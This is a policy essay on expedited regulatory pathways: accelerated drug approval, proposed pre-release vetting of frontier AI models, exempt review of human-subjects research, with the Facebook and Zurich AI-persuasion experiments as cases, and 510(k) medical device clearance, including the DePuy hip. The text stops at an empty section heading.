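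An AI model that runs only on its developer's computers is easier to withdraw than a drug, at least technically. Anthropic shut off Fable 5 for everyone in June. But if a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can copy them, and the developer can't recall the copies. Carpenter and Ezell add that a failed drug does no harm on a shelf, whereas someone could steal and use a model that its developer never released. They therefore ask whether a regulator should have to approve some large training runs before they start.

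### Mandatory vetting of frontier models

*Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), written for the US think tank Third Way, applies the case for a veto to AI. It proposes that companies be required to submit every frontier model for independent evaluation before releasing it in the United States. A model that failed could not go on sale. Companies now choose whether to give their models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing body, and can stop at any time. CAISI's budget is $15 million, and Sexton wants to raise it to at least $100 million a year.

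Sexton shares the Cato Institute's complaint about the June order against Fable 5, but he thinks the problem was the lack of a compulsory process, whereas Cato wanted narrower rules. He says that officials who had taken no part in earlier evaluations acted on a tip from another company, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which he considers similarly capable, faced no such order.

Sexton considers two bodies that could do the vetting. CAISI could draw on classified information, but government agencies can take years over decisions, and developers release new models every few months. A president could also use the vetting power to punish a company. Private auditors licensed by the government might be quicker and more independent of the White House, but the developers would pay them, and they could end up approving everything. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would require these auditors to tell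 the commerce secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk, and the secretary could then suspend the model. Sexton objects that the bill doesn't require anyone to decide, before a model is released, whether to block it.

His own plan still involves triage. He defines frontier models by training volume and capability, so a dangerous model below that threshold would avoid vetting altogether. Other supporters of approval are more hesitant. *Certified Safe* (2024) favours serious consideration of an approval system, but recommends several preparations before it is applied to frontier models. Carpenter and Ezell are unsure that such a system would work. A drug is a fixed molecule, but retraining a model or changing the software around it can alter its risks, so it is hard to say when a "new" model needs a new approval. Regulators also know roughly which organs a drug may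 damage, but have no comparable list for AI.

### Keeping the lane and attaching conditions

Other reformers agree with much of this criticism but want to keep the lane. Kaltenboeck and colleagues give the fullest version of their case in a white paper for the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), which assesses whether drugs are worth their prices. They think early access can be worth the uncertainty when a disease is serious and has few treatments. Their interviewees also worried that if the FDA replaced the lane with approval based on safety alone, companies would have little reason to find out whether their drugs worked, and insurers might not have to pay for them.

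Some of ICER's proposals would make the lane harder to enter. The FDA would reserve it for diseases that shorten lives by more than a set amount. Before approval, the agency would evaluate the proposed surrogate and publish how much it expected patients' health to improve, so that nobody could lower the target after seeing the results. Outside advisers would consider every application, once Congress or the FDA had reformed the advisory committees.

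The next condition is that the confirmatory trial must already be enrolling patients when the FDA approves the drug. A 2022 law lets the agency require this. Enrolling early addresses the problem of recruiting patients after approval. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that trials begun before approval finished sooner, although companies with better drugs may also start their trials earlier.

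For drugs already approved, ICER would have the FDA consider a new rule that starts withdrawal whenever a company misses a deadline without an acceptable excuse. ICER would also have the agency re-examine the groups of drugs with the weakest evidence. Kaltenboeck and colleagues are warier of automatic expiry, because some trials run late for good reasons. They suggest something closer to the European system, in which an approval lapses unless the company applies to renew it. They admit that regular reviews would need staff, which the FDA has been losing.

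Patients would get a rating of how uncertain each drug's benefit is, and would have to consent after hearing that the FDA might withdraw the drug. Insurers would pay no more than the expected value of the benefit and would get money back if the drug failed. ICER also considered waiving patients' charges for drugs in the lane, but this would give companies a reason to delay moving to full approval. Instead, ICER would waive charges for any drug with no alternative treatment.

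Refunds are difficult to collect, especially from a company that has gone bankrupt. Insurers would rather pay in stages as evidence comes in, but manufacturers object that small companies need early sales to pay for the confirmatory trial. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, extend the model of Bates and colleagues to rewards that come in stages and that nobody can take back. They measure evidence on a scale where a useless drug has at most a 1 in *a* chance of ever reaching level *a*. If a company earns a reward *r*₁ on reaching level *a*₁, a further *r*₂ at level *a*₂, and so on, then useless drugs are not worth testing as long as

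*r*₁ ÷ *a*₁ + *r*₂ ÷ *a*₂ + … ≤ *C*

If a trial costs $50 million, a regulator that waits for evidence at level 100 can safely offer a market worth $5 billion. If it allows $400 million of sales at level 10, that uses up $40 million of the $50 million limit, and only another $1 billion is available at level 100. Early sales therefore have to be small if the early evidence is weak. Under accelerated approval, by contrast, the company can sell to every patient covered by the approval from the first day.

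### How long failures can stay

A simple example shows how much the value of an expedited lane depends on withdrawing drugs that don't work. Suppose the lane puts 100 drugs on the market four years early. Fifty work, and each gives patients 10 units of benefit a year. The other 50 don't work, and each does 4 units of harm a year through side effects and wasted money. Without the lane, the working drugs would reach the market in year 4, and the others never would.

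The early benefit is 50 × 10 × 4, or 2,000 units. It stops growing after year 4 because patients would have had the working drugs by then anyway. The failed drugs cause 50 × 4, or 200, units of harm every year until they leave the market.

| Failures leave after | Early benefit | Harm | Net effect of the lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 2,000 | 800 | +1,200 |
| 10 years | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
| 12 years | 2,000 | 2,400 | −400 |

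In general, if *W* drugs work and give *b* units of benefit a year, *F* fail and do *h* units of harm a year, and the lane saves *L* years, then

break-even time = (*W* × *b* × *L*) ÷ (*F* × *h*)

If easier entry attracts weaker candidates, so that 60 of the 100 fail, the break-even time drops from 10 years to under 7. If each failure did 1 unit of harm a year instead of 4, the original 100 drugs would break even at 40 years, and slow withdrawal would hardly matter.

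Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, made a comparable calculation with real drugs. They looked at 90 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2012 and 2020, and at about 179,000 patients on Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people. They estimated that early access added 76,164 years of life, 68 percent of them from three approvals. Forty-one of the 90 uses added no years of life, and four shortened lives. Measured by survival alone, the lane did more good than harm, because most failures left survival unchanged rather than shortening it. But Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion, and the model tracked only whether patients were alive, so it left out any suffering from side effects.

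Breast cancer drugs did much worse, largely because of timing. Three of the six uses prolonged life, and these spent an average of 16 months in the lane before full approval. The three that did not prolong life spent 36 months there before the FDA fully approved or withdrew them. Far more patients therefore had early access to the drugs that didn't help, and about 31,000 patients gained only 1,648 years of life in total.

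Supporters of conditions think that regulators can keep that second period short. ICER reports that the average time to withdrawal for cancer drugs has fallen from 9.5 years to 3.2. In the example, that drop would turn a lane whose benefits barely match its harms into a clearly good one. Supporters can also point to the myeloma drug Pepaxto. Its maker contested withdrawal, as Makena's had, but under the FDA's newer powers the process took 7 months, compared with 30 for Makena.

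Critics doubt that this will last, because the officials who must enforce a deadline face the same companies and families that pressed for the approval. Sarepta missed the deadline for confirming that eteplirsen works and still sells it. Industry fees pay about 80 percent of FDA reviewers' salaries. Critics could accept all of ICER's conditions and still expect the agency to give in when a popular drug fails. In AI, Sexton wants decisions to release a model to be time-limited and reversible wherever possible. Such conditions also need someone with the power to enforce them, and CAISI cannot even require a developer to submit a model.

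## Can entry criteria recognise a new kind of risk?

Deadlines and withdrawal procedures help only if someone reviews a case again. A drug with accelerated approval is due a confirmatory trial, but a study that a university classes as exempt usually gets no second review, so its participants depend on the entry criteria to sort it correctly the first time. The worked example of 1,000 submissions assumed that criteria do not flag hazards their drafters never thought of. Research ethics is a good test of that assumption because its criteria are public and detailed, and researchers have since tried things the drafters could not have foreseen.

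### Three levels of review

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021) sets out the Common Rule's three levels of review. At the highest level, the full board meets to discuss the study. A majority of members must attend, including at least one whose main concerns are not scientific, and a majority of those present must approve the study.

Expedited review, in the regulations' narrow sense, is mainly for minor changes to approved studies and for kinds of research on a list that HHS keeps. The board member who does the review can do anything the full board can except reject a study, so she has to send any study she thinks should not go ahead to the full board. A study on the list also no longer qualifies if she decides that it involves more than minimal risk, meaning more harm or discomfort than people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine physical and psychological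 tests. Because that standard is general, she can apply it to a danger that nobody has written down.

Exempt is the lowest level of review. According to HHS, a study is exempt if everything it does with people falls within one or more of eight categories, up from six before the 2018 revision.

| Exempt category | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| 1. Normal teaching practices in ordinary educational settings | Unlikely to harm students' learning or the assessment of teachers |
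| 2. Educational tests, surveys, interviews and observation of public behaviour | Anonymous records, or answers that would do no damage if they leaked, or limited IRB review |
| 3. Benign behavioural interventions with adults | Agreement in advance, plus one of the three privacy conditions in category 2 |
| 4. New uses of existing personal data or biological samples, without consent | Data already public, or recorded without identifiers, or covered by certain federal privacy rules |
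| 5. Federal studies of public benefit programmes | The agency lists the project publicly before it starts |
| 6. Taste tests and studies of food quality | Wholesome food without additives, or ingredients at levels that regulators have found safe |
| 7. Storing identifiable data or samples for later research | Broad consent to future research, and limited IRB review |
| 8. Research on identifiable data or samples under broad consent | Limited IRB review, and no plan to give people their individual results |

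Most of these categories describe a method or a source of data. The federal text has no general minimal-risk test for exempt studies, so a survey that meets the conditions of category 2 is exempt whether or not anyone has assessed its risk. The University of Oregon's *Exempt Review Changes* does tell researchers that exempt research is no greater than minimal risk, which is a sensible working rule for a review office.

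Under limited IRB review, a board member must check the arrangements for privacy and confidentiality in some exempt studies, such as a survey that records people's names and could harm them if it leaked. The regulations do not require the member to consider whether the questions themselves might hurt someone.

### Which harms the criteria mention

A survey of adults can qualify for category 2 in three ways. The researcher can record the answers so that nobody can readily tell who gave them. The researcher can also collect only answers whose disclosure would not expose people to prosecution or lawsuits, or damage their finances, job prospects, education or reputation. Otherwise, a board member can approve the privacy arrangements. All three address the risk that an outsider learns who said what.

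Suppose a researcher sends adults an anonymous questionnaire asking them to describe in detail the worst thing a parent ever did to them. Some will find it very distressing. The questionnaire still fits category 2 because it is anonymous, and nothing in the conditions prompts the sorter to consider the distress.

Officials concentrated on disclosure because much modern research has no contact with its subjects and only analyses existing data or samples, as they explained in the Federal Register's *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017). The risks of such research are "largely informational, not physical", though they can be significant. Officials also admitted that the volume of data, the ease of sharing it and the ways of using it to identify people were not "even imaginable" when the government adopted the Common Rule in 1991. The government rewrote the criteria around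 this new kind of risk about 26 years after that.

The revised rule requires federal agencies to reconsider what counts as identifiable information at least every four years, with help from experts in matching anonymous data to people. They must also publish a list of technologies that produce identifiable information. These steps could catch a new way of identifying people, which is an improvement, but they would not catch a harm unrelated to identity. HHS must also re-evaluate its list for expedited review at least every eight years, but the list on its website dates from 1998.

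### A category that asks about harm

Category 3 comes closest to a general question about risk. A benign behavioural intervention must be brief, harmless, painless and not physically invasive. It must be unlikely to have a significant lasting bad effect on the subjects, and the researcher must have no reason to think they will find it offensive or embarrassing. The regulations give as examples playing an online game, solving puzzles under different noise conditions and dividing a small sum of money with someone else. The subjects must be adults who agree in advance, and the researcher may collect data only through their words, their typing, or audio and video recording. If the study involves deception, they must first agree to be misled or not told about its nature or purpose.

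A federal advisory committee worked through some cases in guidance published by HHS (2017). It interpreted "brief" as a few minutes to a few hours, all on one day. A study that plays music every night for two weeks to nursing home residents who have agreed to it therefore falls outside the category, although the committee considered the music benign. A health club study that counts steps with a Fitbit also falls outside, because a device collects the data. A study that times students on a word puzzle with no solution is exempt.

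In the committee's most instructive case, college students agree to use a simulated dating app, knowing that the researchers are withholding something. Each student is rejected by a prospective date who is a member of the research team. The study could easily satisfy the conditions on age, length, consent and privacy, but the committee still ruled it out because many students would feel ashamed or humiliated, even after learning the truth.

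Fixed limits excluded two harmless studies, while a judgement about how people would feel excluded the troubling one. An open-ended condition can catch a harm that is on no list if the person applying it imagines that harm. This is easy for romantic rejection, which most people have experienced, but much harder for a new kind of harm.

Suppose a researcher recruits adults who agree in advance to be misled about the study's purpose, and has each of them spend an hour with a chatbot designed to weaken their trust in vaccines. She records no names, and the session is brief, painless and non-invasive. Whether the study is exempt depends on the words "harmless" and "lasting". A researcher who thinks of the session as a conversation might well decide that it meets both conditions. Someone else might worry that a mother will leave the study and cancel her child's vaccination. But the child is not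 a subject, and the condition about lasting effects covers only subjects.

### Who makes the decision

Since the regulations let each institution choose who decides, the same study may get a careful reading at one university and hardly any at another. HHS advises against leaving the decision to investigators, because they have an interest in the answer and may lack detailed knowledge of the regulations. It also recommends recording which category a study fitted, so that an auditor can check the decision. HHS keeps the final say over research it funds or conducts.

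Many institutions combine self-assessment with checking. At the University of Oregon, researchers fill in a self-assessment and then a worksheet for the relevant category, and compliance staff confirm the result before the study begins. At the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, IRB chairs and staff decide. Christine DeLussey, who supervises the hospital's IRB operations, says in *Suggestions for Improving Exempt Determinations by IRBs* (Young, 2019) that about 10 percent of studies come in as exempt but don't qualify, and that investigators generally want the lowest level of oversight. Erica Heath, the retired IRB director, attributed such mistakes to definitions that are hard to understand, and did not think people were trying to get away with anything. Both explanations are reasons to have someone other than the investigator check whether a study qualifies.

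In 2015 the government proposed nearly the opposite. Federal agencies would build an online decision tool, and researchers would use it to answer questions about a planned study. *Unpacking the NPRM*, a commentary from PRIM&R, an association for research ethics professionals, says the tool would classify the study as exempt, not exempt, or in need of an experienced reviewer. The agencies expected that investigators would often use it themselves. In a passage quoted by RAPS, they said that using the tool would remove the need for further review and the institution's worry about liability for letting investigators decide.

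The third verdict was a good idea in principle, because it allowed doubtful cases to be sent for review. But software can return "in need of review" only if the answers contain something its designers programmed it to treat as doubtful. A researcher with an unfamiliar kind of study could answer every question honestly and still receive an exemption. The university, promised protection from liability, would then have had less reason to check the study itself.

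The government never tested any of this, because it had not built the tool when it asked for comments. COGR (2015), which represents research universities, replied that it could not adequately comment on the usefulness of a tool that did not exist. Other commenters objected that the proposals gave investigators too much leeway, and one argued that issuing a final rule without showing the public the missing documents would be unlawful. According to the Federal Register, the final rule dropped or rewrote proposals that relied on standards not yet proposed, and it no longer required institutions to make exemption decisions in any specified way. Stockdale, a commentator quoted in Relias Media's *Common Rule Change Took Six Years to Complete*, was very glad and called self-determination by tool "a terrible idea". He may have been right, but because the tool was never tested, its fate is not evidence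 that software sorts worse than people do.

### How often people sort wrongly

The best evidence on how well people sort studies into levels of review comes from the hospitals of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). In *Assessing the Quality and Performance of Institutional Review Boards*, Hall, Feske and colleagues (2020) examined 313 protocols (study plans) that VA review boards had already approved: 140 at a full meeting, 113 by expedited review and 60 as exempt. They used HHS's published decision charts to determine the correct level for each protocol, then compared it with the level the board had used.

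| Level the board used | Protocols | Agreement with the charts | Approximate number that disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full board | 140 | 97.8% | 3 |
| Expedited review | 113 | 93.8% | 7 |
| Exempt | 60 | 75% | 15 |

A protocol wrongly assigned to full-board review can only get more review than it needs, because there is no higher level. Errors in the exempt group were more worrying, since ten of the 60 exempt protocols needed IRB review, six by the expedited procedure and four by the full board. The other five disagreements involved protocols that did not need review.

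Ten out of 60 is 17 percent, but with so few protocols the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 28 percent. Exempt studies also made up 19 percent of the sample, but only about 6 percent of all VA protocols from 2016 to 2018 (Tsan, 2025, *Impact of the Revised Common Rule on Enhancing Human Research Subject Protections*). The sample's overall error rate is therefore a poor guide to the whole system. The sample also contained only approved protocols, so it excluded any studies that researchers never submitted.

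Tsan reports that the VA's routine auditors checked protocols more than 31,000 times between 2016 and 2024 and found one that researchers had conducted without the IRB approval it needed. By contrast, Hall and colleagues found ten in a sample of 60. The most likely explanation is that the routine auditors largely accepted exempt labels as correct, while Hall and colleagues reclassified every protocol themselves. If so, this is another case of misses staying hidden because nobody rechecks the cases that passed.

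Even the ten errors don't show whether the criteria can recognise new risks. Hall and colleagues measured how well people applied the written criteria, not how well the criteria identify dangerous research. If a board had correctly classed the questionnaire about cruel parents as exempt, that would have counted as a success. In the terms of the worked example, the study measured errors on hazards the criteria mention. Misses on hazards they don't mention would be additional, and a check against the charts cannot find them.

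### The Facebook experiment

In January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of almost 690,000 users for a week without telling them, to test whether moods spread through a social network. It hid some of their friends' posts containing positive words from one group of users, and some containing negative words from another. People who saw fewer positive posts used only about one fewer positive word in every thousand words they wrote. Adam Kramer of Facebook published the results in June 2014 with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, academics who had worked together at Cornell University, and many users were furious.

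Critics often describe the experiment as a failure of ethics review. It was able to proceed because of two parts of the Common Rule other than the exempt categories.

The first was the rule's scope, since the Common Rule applies to research that a participating federal agency conducts, funds or otherwise regulates. Facebook is a private company and ran the experiment for its own purposes, so it had no duty to submit the plan to anyone. The journal that published the paper, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, made this point in an expression of concern. It also regretted that the company might not have followed the usual principles of consent.

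The second was the definition of research on human subjects, which ended Cornell's involvement before any ethical question arose. Scientists do such research if they obtain data through intervention or interaction with living people, or if they obtain or use identifiable private information about them. Cornell's board decided that Hancock had done neither, because Facebook had run the experiment and he saw only the results, so no review was necessary. Yet the published paper credits all three authors with designing the research. The definition depends on who handles the data, which made sense when the person who designed an experiment normally ran it too.

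The experiment would not have qualified under today's category 3 either, because the users did not agree in advance, nobody warned them of any deception, and the intervention lasted a week. It would therefore have gone to a board even if nobody had foreseen emotional manipulation by news feed. Asking whether people have agreed can help catch studies that carry an unfamiliar harm, because the answer does not depend on what the harm is.

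A board might still have approved the experiment. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer argued at the time that this would have been reasonable, since boards may waive consent for some minimal-risk research that would be impracticable otherwise. Facebook already filtered every user's feed every day. If minimal risk means the risk of daily life, an experiment can look harmless merely because a company already does much the same thing to everybody.

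### The Zurich experiment

In April 2025, the moderators of a Reddit forum called Change My View told members that researchers at the University of Zurich had been experimenting on them. Members post an opinion on the forum and invite others to argue against it. Over about four months, the researchers had used AI-controlled accounts to post more than 1,700 comments, and measured how often the comments changed someone's mind. Some accounts posed as people with relevant experience, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. For some comments, the researchers used another AI model to guess traits such as age, sex and political views from a user's posting history, so that the argument could be tailored to that user. The forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments.

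The Common Rule did not apply to this case because it covers a Swiss university's project only if a US agency supports or regulates it. Switzerland's Human Research Act requires approval from an official ethics committee for research on diseases and on the structure and function of the human body. A study of political persuasion does not appear to qualify. The only remaining review was by a faculty ethics committee at the university, whose opinions were not binding.

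The university later said that the committee had considered the project in 2024 and found this part of it exceptionally challenging. The committee had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The researchers went ahead without informing participants and broke the forum's rules. According to the moderators, the researchers also switched to personalised arguments without going back to the committee. After the complaints, the university formally warned the lead researcher and said it would review such studies more strictly. The researchers decided not to publish.

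Under the US criteria, the experiment as a whole would not have been exempt. Arguing with someone under a false identity is not a survey, and category 3 did not apply either because nobody had agreed to take part. The profiling alone might have been exempt, because category 4 covers new uses of identifiable private information that is publicly available, with no requirement to remove names. Posts on an open forum may not even count as private information. A researcher who used AI to guess the politics and personal circumstances of thousands of Reddit users, but never contacted them, would have a good case for needing no IRB review.

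The exemption for public data makes sense if the only danger is disclosure, because anyone can already read the data. But a model can use a hundred harmless comments to infer something their author never disclosed. The criteria would most clearly have missed a new kind of risk in this part of the project.

The change of plan exposes another weakness in sorting studies at entry, because a study can change substantially afterwards. The VA's guidance, *Exempt Research*, requires investigators to file an amendment before changing an exempt study. That rule depends on the investigator noticing that the change matters, or at least remembering to file.

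### Is most exempt research harmless anyway?

Defenders of exemption can reply that these problems concern rare kinds of study. Most exempt projects are surveys, classroom comparisons and reviews of old records, and a committee has little to add to them. CITI Program, which trains researchers in ethics, argues that institutions use the exemptions too little because they apply the criteria more strictly than the regulations require. It quotes the consultant Jaime Hernandez, who says there is "no ethical or regulatory duty to eliminate all research risks."

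VA records offer some support. The exempt share of active protocols rose from 6.1 percent in 2016 to 21.9 percent in 2024. If many of the newly exempt studies had been dangerous, injuries might have increased too. Tsan found 15 serious, unanticipated, research-related adverse events among the 3,801 protocols audited in 2016, and 25 among 3,201 in 2024. The rate fluctuated in between, peaking in 2018, before the revised rule took effect, and showed no statistically significant trend.

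This evidence is weaker than it seems. The figures count only events that an IRB had judged serious, unexpected and connected with the research. Exempt studies have no continuing IRB oversight, so an injury in one is less likely to reach a board and be counted. The figures also do not separate exempt studies from the rest.

Tsan is more pessimistic, because other measures got worse. The share of audited consent documents that were missing or unsigned rose from 0.03 to 0.12 percent, and the share of missing privacy authorisations rose from 0.56 to 0.85 percent. He blames the revised rule. But neither measure is much evidence of whether exempt research is safe. Exempt studies do not have to meet the Common Rule's ordinary consent requirements, so the missing or unsigned documents probably belonged mostly to studies that boards had reviewed. Both measures were also at their worst in 2021, when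 the pandemic was disrupting hospitals.

Full boards miss things too, which is awkward for critics of expedited review. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* describes a study by Lidz and colleagues of 104 reviews by 20 IRB panels at ten large medical institutions. The panels consistently discussed the consent form and asked for changes to it in 88 percent of cases. But half of the reviews included no comparison of risks and benefits, which is a central part of the board's job. Among studies with more than minimal risk, 21 percent of reviews did not address ways to reduce it. Members may have considered these matters beforehand without raising them at the meeting. Still, a panel that spends its time on the wording of the consent form seems unlikely to spot an unfamiliar danger. Tsan also points out that before the 2018 revision, nobody had shown that any procedure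 improved protection.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a board weighing a study's risks should also not consider the possible long-range effects of applying its findings, such as effects on public policy. The provision keeps boards from blocking research because they dislike its political implications. But if a study finds the most effective way for AI accounts to change people's minds, the greatest danger may be that someone else uses the method. A board that followed the rule would not consider that danger, however carefully it read the plan.

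Sending every survey to a full board would therefore be a poor remedy. The evidence better supports a brief review by someone other than the researcher, who can stop a study for a reason that isn't on any list. Some institutions already do this informally. Adrienne Bonilla, assistant vice president for research at the University at Albany, calls it "mission creep" when a university worried about lawsuits and headlines insists on reviewing a study that the rules would exempt. These extra reviews waste time on many harmless questionnaires, but they also give reviewers a chance to notice an unfamiliar hazard. An institution that stops doing them to save time needs another way to identify new kinds of study. The Zurich committee recognised its problem without any criterion for covert AI persuasion, but it had no power to stop the experiment.

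## Does resemblance to an accepted product show that a new one is safe?

Reviewers can let a new product through an expedited lane if it closely resembles one already in use, without needing a list of hazards. In principle this covers dangers that nobody thought to list, because a close copy of a safe product should be safe even in ways nobody has tested. US law applies this test to thousands of medical devices a year, and the EU code applies it to AI models judged similarly safe to an accepted one. The test works only if the older product was safe and the new one is like it in every way that affects safety.

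### How a device gets cleared

Before 1976, the FDA generally did not review medical devices before companies sold them. That year Congress divided types of device into three classes by risk: class I for low-risk devices such as toothbrushes, class II for moderate-risk ones such as infusion pumps, and class III for high-risk ones. Congress intended class III devices to go through premarket approval, the full review for devices, which requires a company to show that its product is safe and effective. Under section 510(k) of the law, companies notify the FDA at least 90 days before they start selling most other reviewed devices, and the agency decides whether each device is substantially equivalent to a predicate. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), about a third of devices came to market through 510(k) clearance and 1 percent through premarket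 approval. Most of the rest were exempt from any review before sale.

To be substantially equivalent, a new device must have the same intended use as its predicate and either the same technological characteristics or evidence that the differences are acceptable. If its materials, design or energy source differ significantly, the company has to show that it is as safe and effective as the predicate and raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. This test screens out very few devices with new technology, though companies may submit only those they expect to pass. Such devices made up about 15 percent of the class II and III submissions that the FDA decided in fiscal years 2005 to 2007, and the agency found 99.5 percent of them equivalent.

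The first predicates were the devices already on sale in 1976. The FDA classified each type of device after an expert panel considered its risks and recommended a class, but neither checked whether individual products were safe or worked. Since 1990 the law has also let companies use later devices, cleared by comparison with the old ones, as predicates. The chain behind a new device can therefore run back decades to a product that nobody reviewed. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traces 183 descendants to Mersilene Mesh, which was on sale before 1976. Eleven meshes had more than 100 descendants each, and the FDA's public summaries contained no clinical data for any of them.

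### The DePuy hip

In a metal-on-metal artificial hip, the ball and the surface of the cup it turns in are both metal. The FDA cleared one of these hips, DePuy's ASR XL, in July 2008 without a clinical study. Congress had meant class III devices like this one to get full review, but it had also let them use the lighter 510(k) clearance until the FDA either moved them to a lower class or wrote rules requiring premarket approval. In 1990, Congress told the FDA to set a schedule for doing one or the other. At the end of 2012, 19 types of class III device could still use 510(k) clearance.

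Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, used FDA documents to trace the ASR XL's predicates, their predicates, and so on. They went back more than five decades and found 95 devices, including 52 cup components. The ASR XL's surface, metal-on-metal joint and ball size each resembled those of its predicates, although its ball was larger. No earlier device had combined all three features, according to RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013). The chain ended with three hips from before 1976, the McKee-Farrar, the Ring and the Sivash. Their makers had discontinued them long before 2008 because they needed revision (surgery to replace or repair the implant) much more often than other hips.

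The difference in ball size mattered. A study in The Lancet, reported by RAPS, found that the failure rate of metal-on-metal hips rose by 2 percent for each extra millimetre. At that rate, a ball 10 millimetres wider would fail about 22 percent more often.

Australia's joint registry, which records how long implants last, reported high revision rates for DePuy's ASR design in 2007, according to *Framing the failure of medical implants*. It reported the same problem with the ASR XL itself in September 2008, two months after the American clearance. DePuy recalled the device in Australia in 2009, citing "declining demand". In 2010 the registry for England and Wales reported a five-year revision rate of about 13 percent, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements combined. DePuy then recalled the device worldwide.

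Patients first noticed unexplained pain. The two metal surfaces were grinding tiny particles off each other, which raised cobalt and chromium levels in the blood and could inflame the tissue around the joint. Some hips were failing without pain, and only a blood test could detect the problem. Redberg, a cardiologist, said in UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013) that repeat operations would leave some people needing walkers or wheelchairs, and could kill. Early studies cited in *Outcomes After Metal-on-metal Hip Revision Surgery Depend on the Reason for Failure* suggested that half of the patients who had revision surgery because of metal debris suffered major complications, and more than a third needed another operation. *The 10-year outcomes of the ASR XL Acetabular System* (Jin, Ran and colleagues, 2019) followed 74 Chinese patients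 for an average of about seven years, during which surgeons revised 18 of the hips.

Ardaugh and colleagues think a clinical trial might have revealed the problem, since the excess revisions were visible in the Australian registry after nine months. This is uncertain, because a registry covers far more patients than a typical trial. With five-year revision rates of 13 and 3 percent, a trial with 200 patients in each group would be expected to have about 26 revisions in one and 6 in the other. That is a clear difference, but a company would have had to wait five years to see it. Full review would have helped most by requiring some evidence from patients, since the 510(k) route required none.

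### What the Institute of Medicine concluded

The FDA had already asked the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, whether 510(k) clearance protected patients well. The Institute replied in 2011 that, with some exceptions, the process is not meant to evaluate safety and effectiveness, and that no reform could change this while the standard was equivalence to any previously cleared device. A finding of equivalence means that a new device is as safe as its predicate, but this doesn't show that the new device is safe if nobody knows how safe the predicate is. The Institute advised against spending more money on the process and wanted Congress to replace it once the FDA had gathered enough information to design something better.

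The same committee did not believe there was a public health crisis, and was careful not to suggest that "all, many, or even any" cleared devices were unsafe. It thought long use of the old devices gave at least some confidence in them, but found the data on devices after sale too poor to show how much harm they did. Long use is good evidence if doctors would notice a failure and connect it with the device. A failed hip implant is hard to overlook, but one surgeon sees too few of them to know that a particular model fails four times as often as the rest, so it took national registries to establish this.

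### Devices descended from recalled ones

A company can use a recalled device as a predicate. The law excludes a predicate only if the FDA ordered it off the market or a court found it misbranded or adulterated, but most recalls are voluntary. Jeffrey Shuren, then head of the FDA's device centre, said in 2012 that the agency was legally bound to accept any other eligible predicate.

Two studies in the medical journal JAMA in January 2023 examined the consequences. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* started with 156 cleared devices that had a Class I recall between 2017 and 2021. A Class I recall is the most serious kind, for defects likely to cause grave harm or death. Of the 127 devices whose predicates the researchers could identify, 56 (44 percent) had relied on a predicate with a Class I recall of its own. They also compared devices cleared on the basis of a predicate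 with a Class I recall to matched controls, and found them 6.4 times as likely to have a Class I recall themselves (95 percent confidence interval, 3.6 to 11.4).

*Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* covered a much larger group, 35,176 devices cleared between 2003 and 2018. By the end of 2020, companies or the FDA had recalled 11.4 percent of them, counting only the two more serious classes of recall. Devices that cited predicates with three or more ongoing recalls were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be recalled than devices whose predicates had none (95 percent interval 2.8 to 15.8). Devices that cited more predicates also had slightly more recalls, which is consistent with the concern about a hip assembled from separately accepted features.

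Neither study shows that a bad predicate causes a bad device. Some kinds of product are harder to make safely, so a pump and its predicate may both have problems without sharing a particular flaw. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* shows that the kind of product matters. It found that devices with premarket approval were 2.7 times as likely to be recalled as those with 510(k) clearance, and 7.3 times as likely to have a Class I recall. Full review presumably did not make these devices worse, since they were high-risk to begin with. Matching should remove some of this problem from the first JAMA study, but only to the extent that the matched devices were similar in risk.

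The effect on the whole system also looks small. Only about 280 devices in the larger study (0.8 percent) cited predicates with three or more recalls under way. Even if those predicates caused the entire difference, they would account for about 26 of the 4,007 recalled devices. A ban on recalled predicates would be a sensible precaution, but most recalls would still happen.

### The FDA's response

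Eight months after the studies, the FDA published draft advice, *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device* (2023). It recommends predicates that were tested by well-established methods, still perform as expected, and have no unresolved safety problems or design-related recalls. If no such predicate exists, the company should explain how its new device avoids the known fault in the predicate it uses. The advice is not binding and does not change the legal test, so a company could still choose a recalled predicate.

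The FDA had earlier considered publicising devices that relied on predicates more than ten years old. It dropped the idea because an old implant may have a long safety record, whereas a recent software device may have better security. In the larger JAMA study, devices whose newest predicate was older had slightly fewer recalls, which gives this reasoning some support.

The advice is still a draft. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put it on the "Under Construction" list, below two lists of documents the agency planned to publish that year. In December 2025, the industry group AdvaMed and the manufacturer Abbott asked the FDA to withdraw the draft, arguing that its recommendations had no basis in the statute and would make reviews unpredictable (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Commentors ask FDA to withdraw 510(k) and thermal effects guidances*). They have a point about the law,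 given what Shuren said in 2012, but Congress could change the law. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) describes AI-enabled devices and robotic surgery as the top priorities for fiscal 2027. In June 2026, the agency stopped requiring 510(k) submissions for thirteen product codes it considers low-risk, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens.

### The arithmetic of drift

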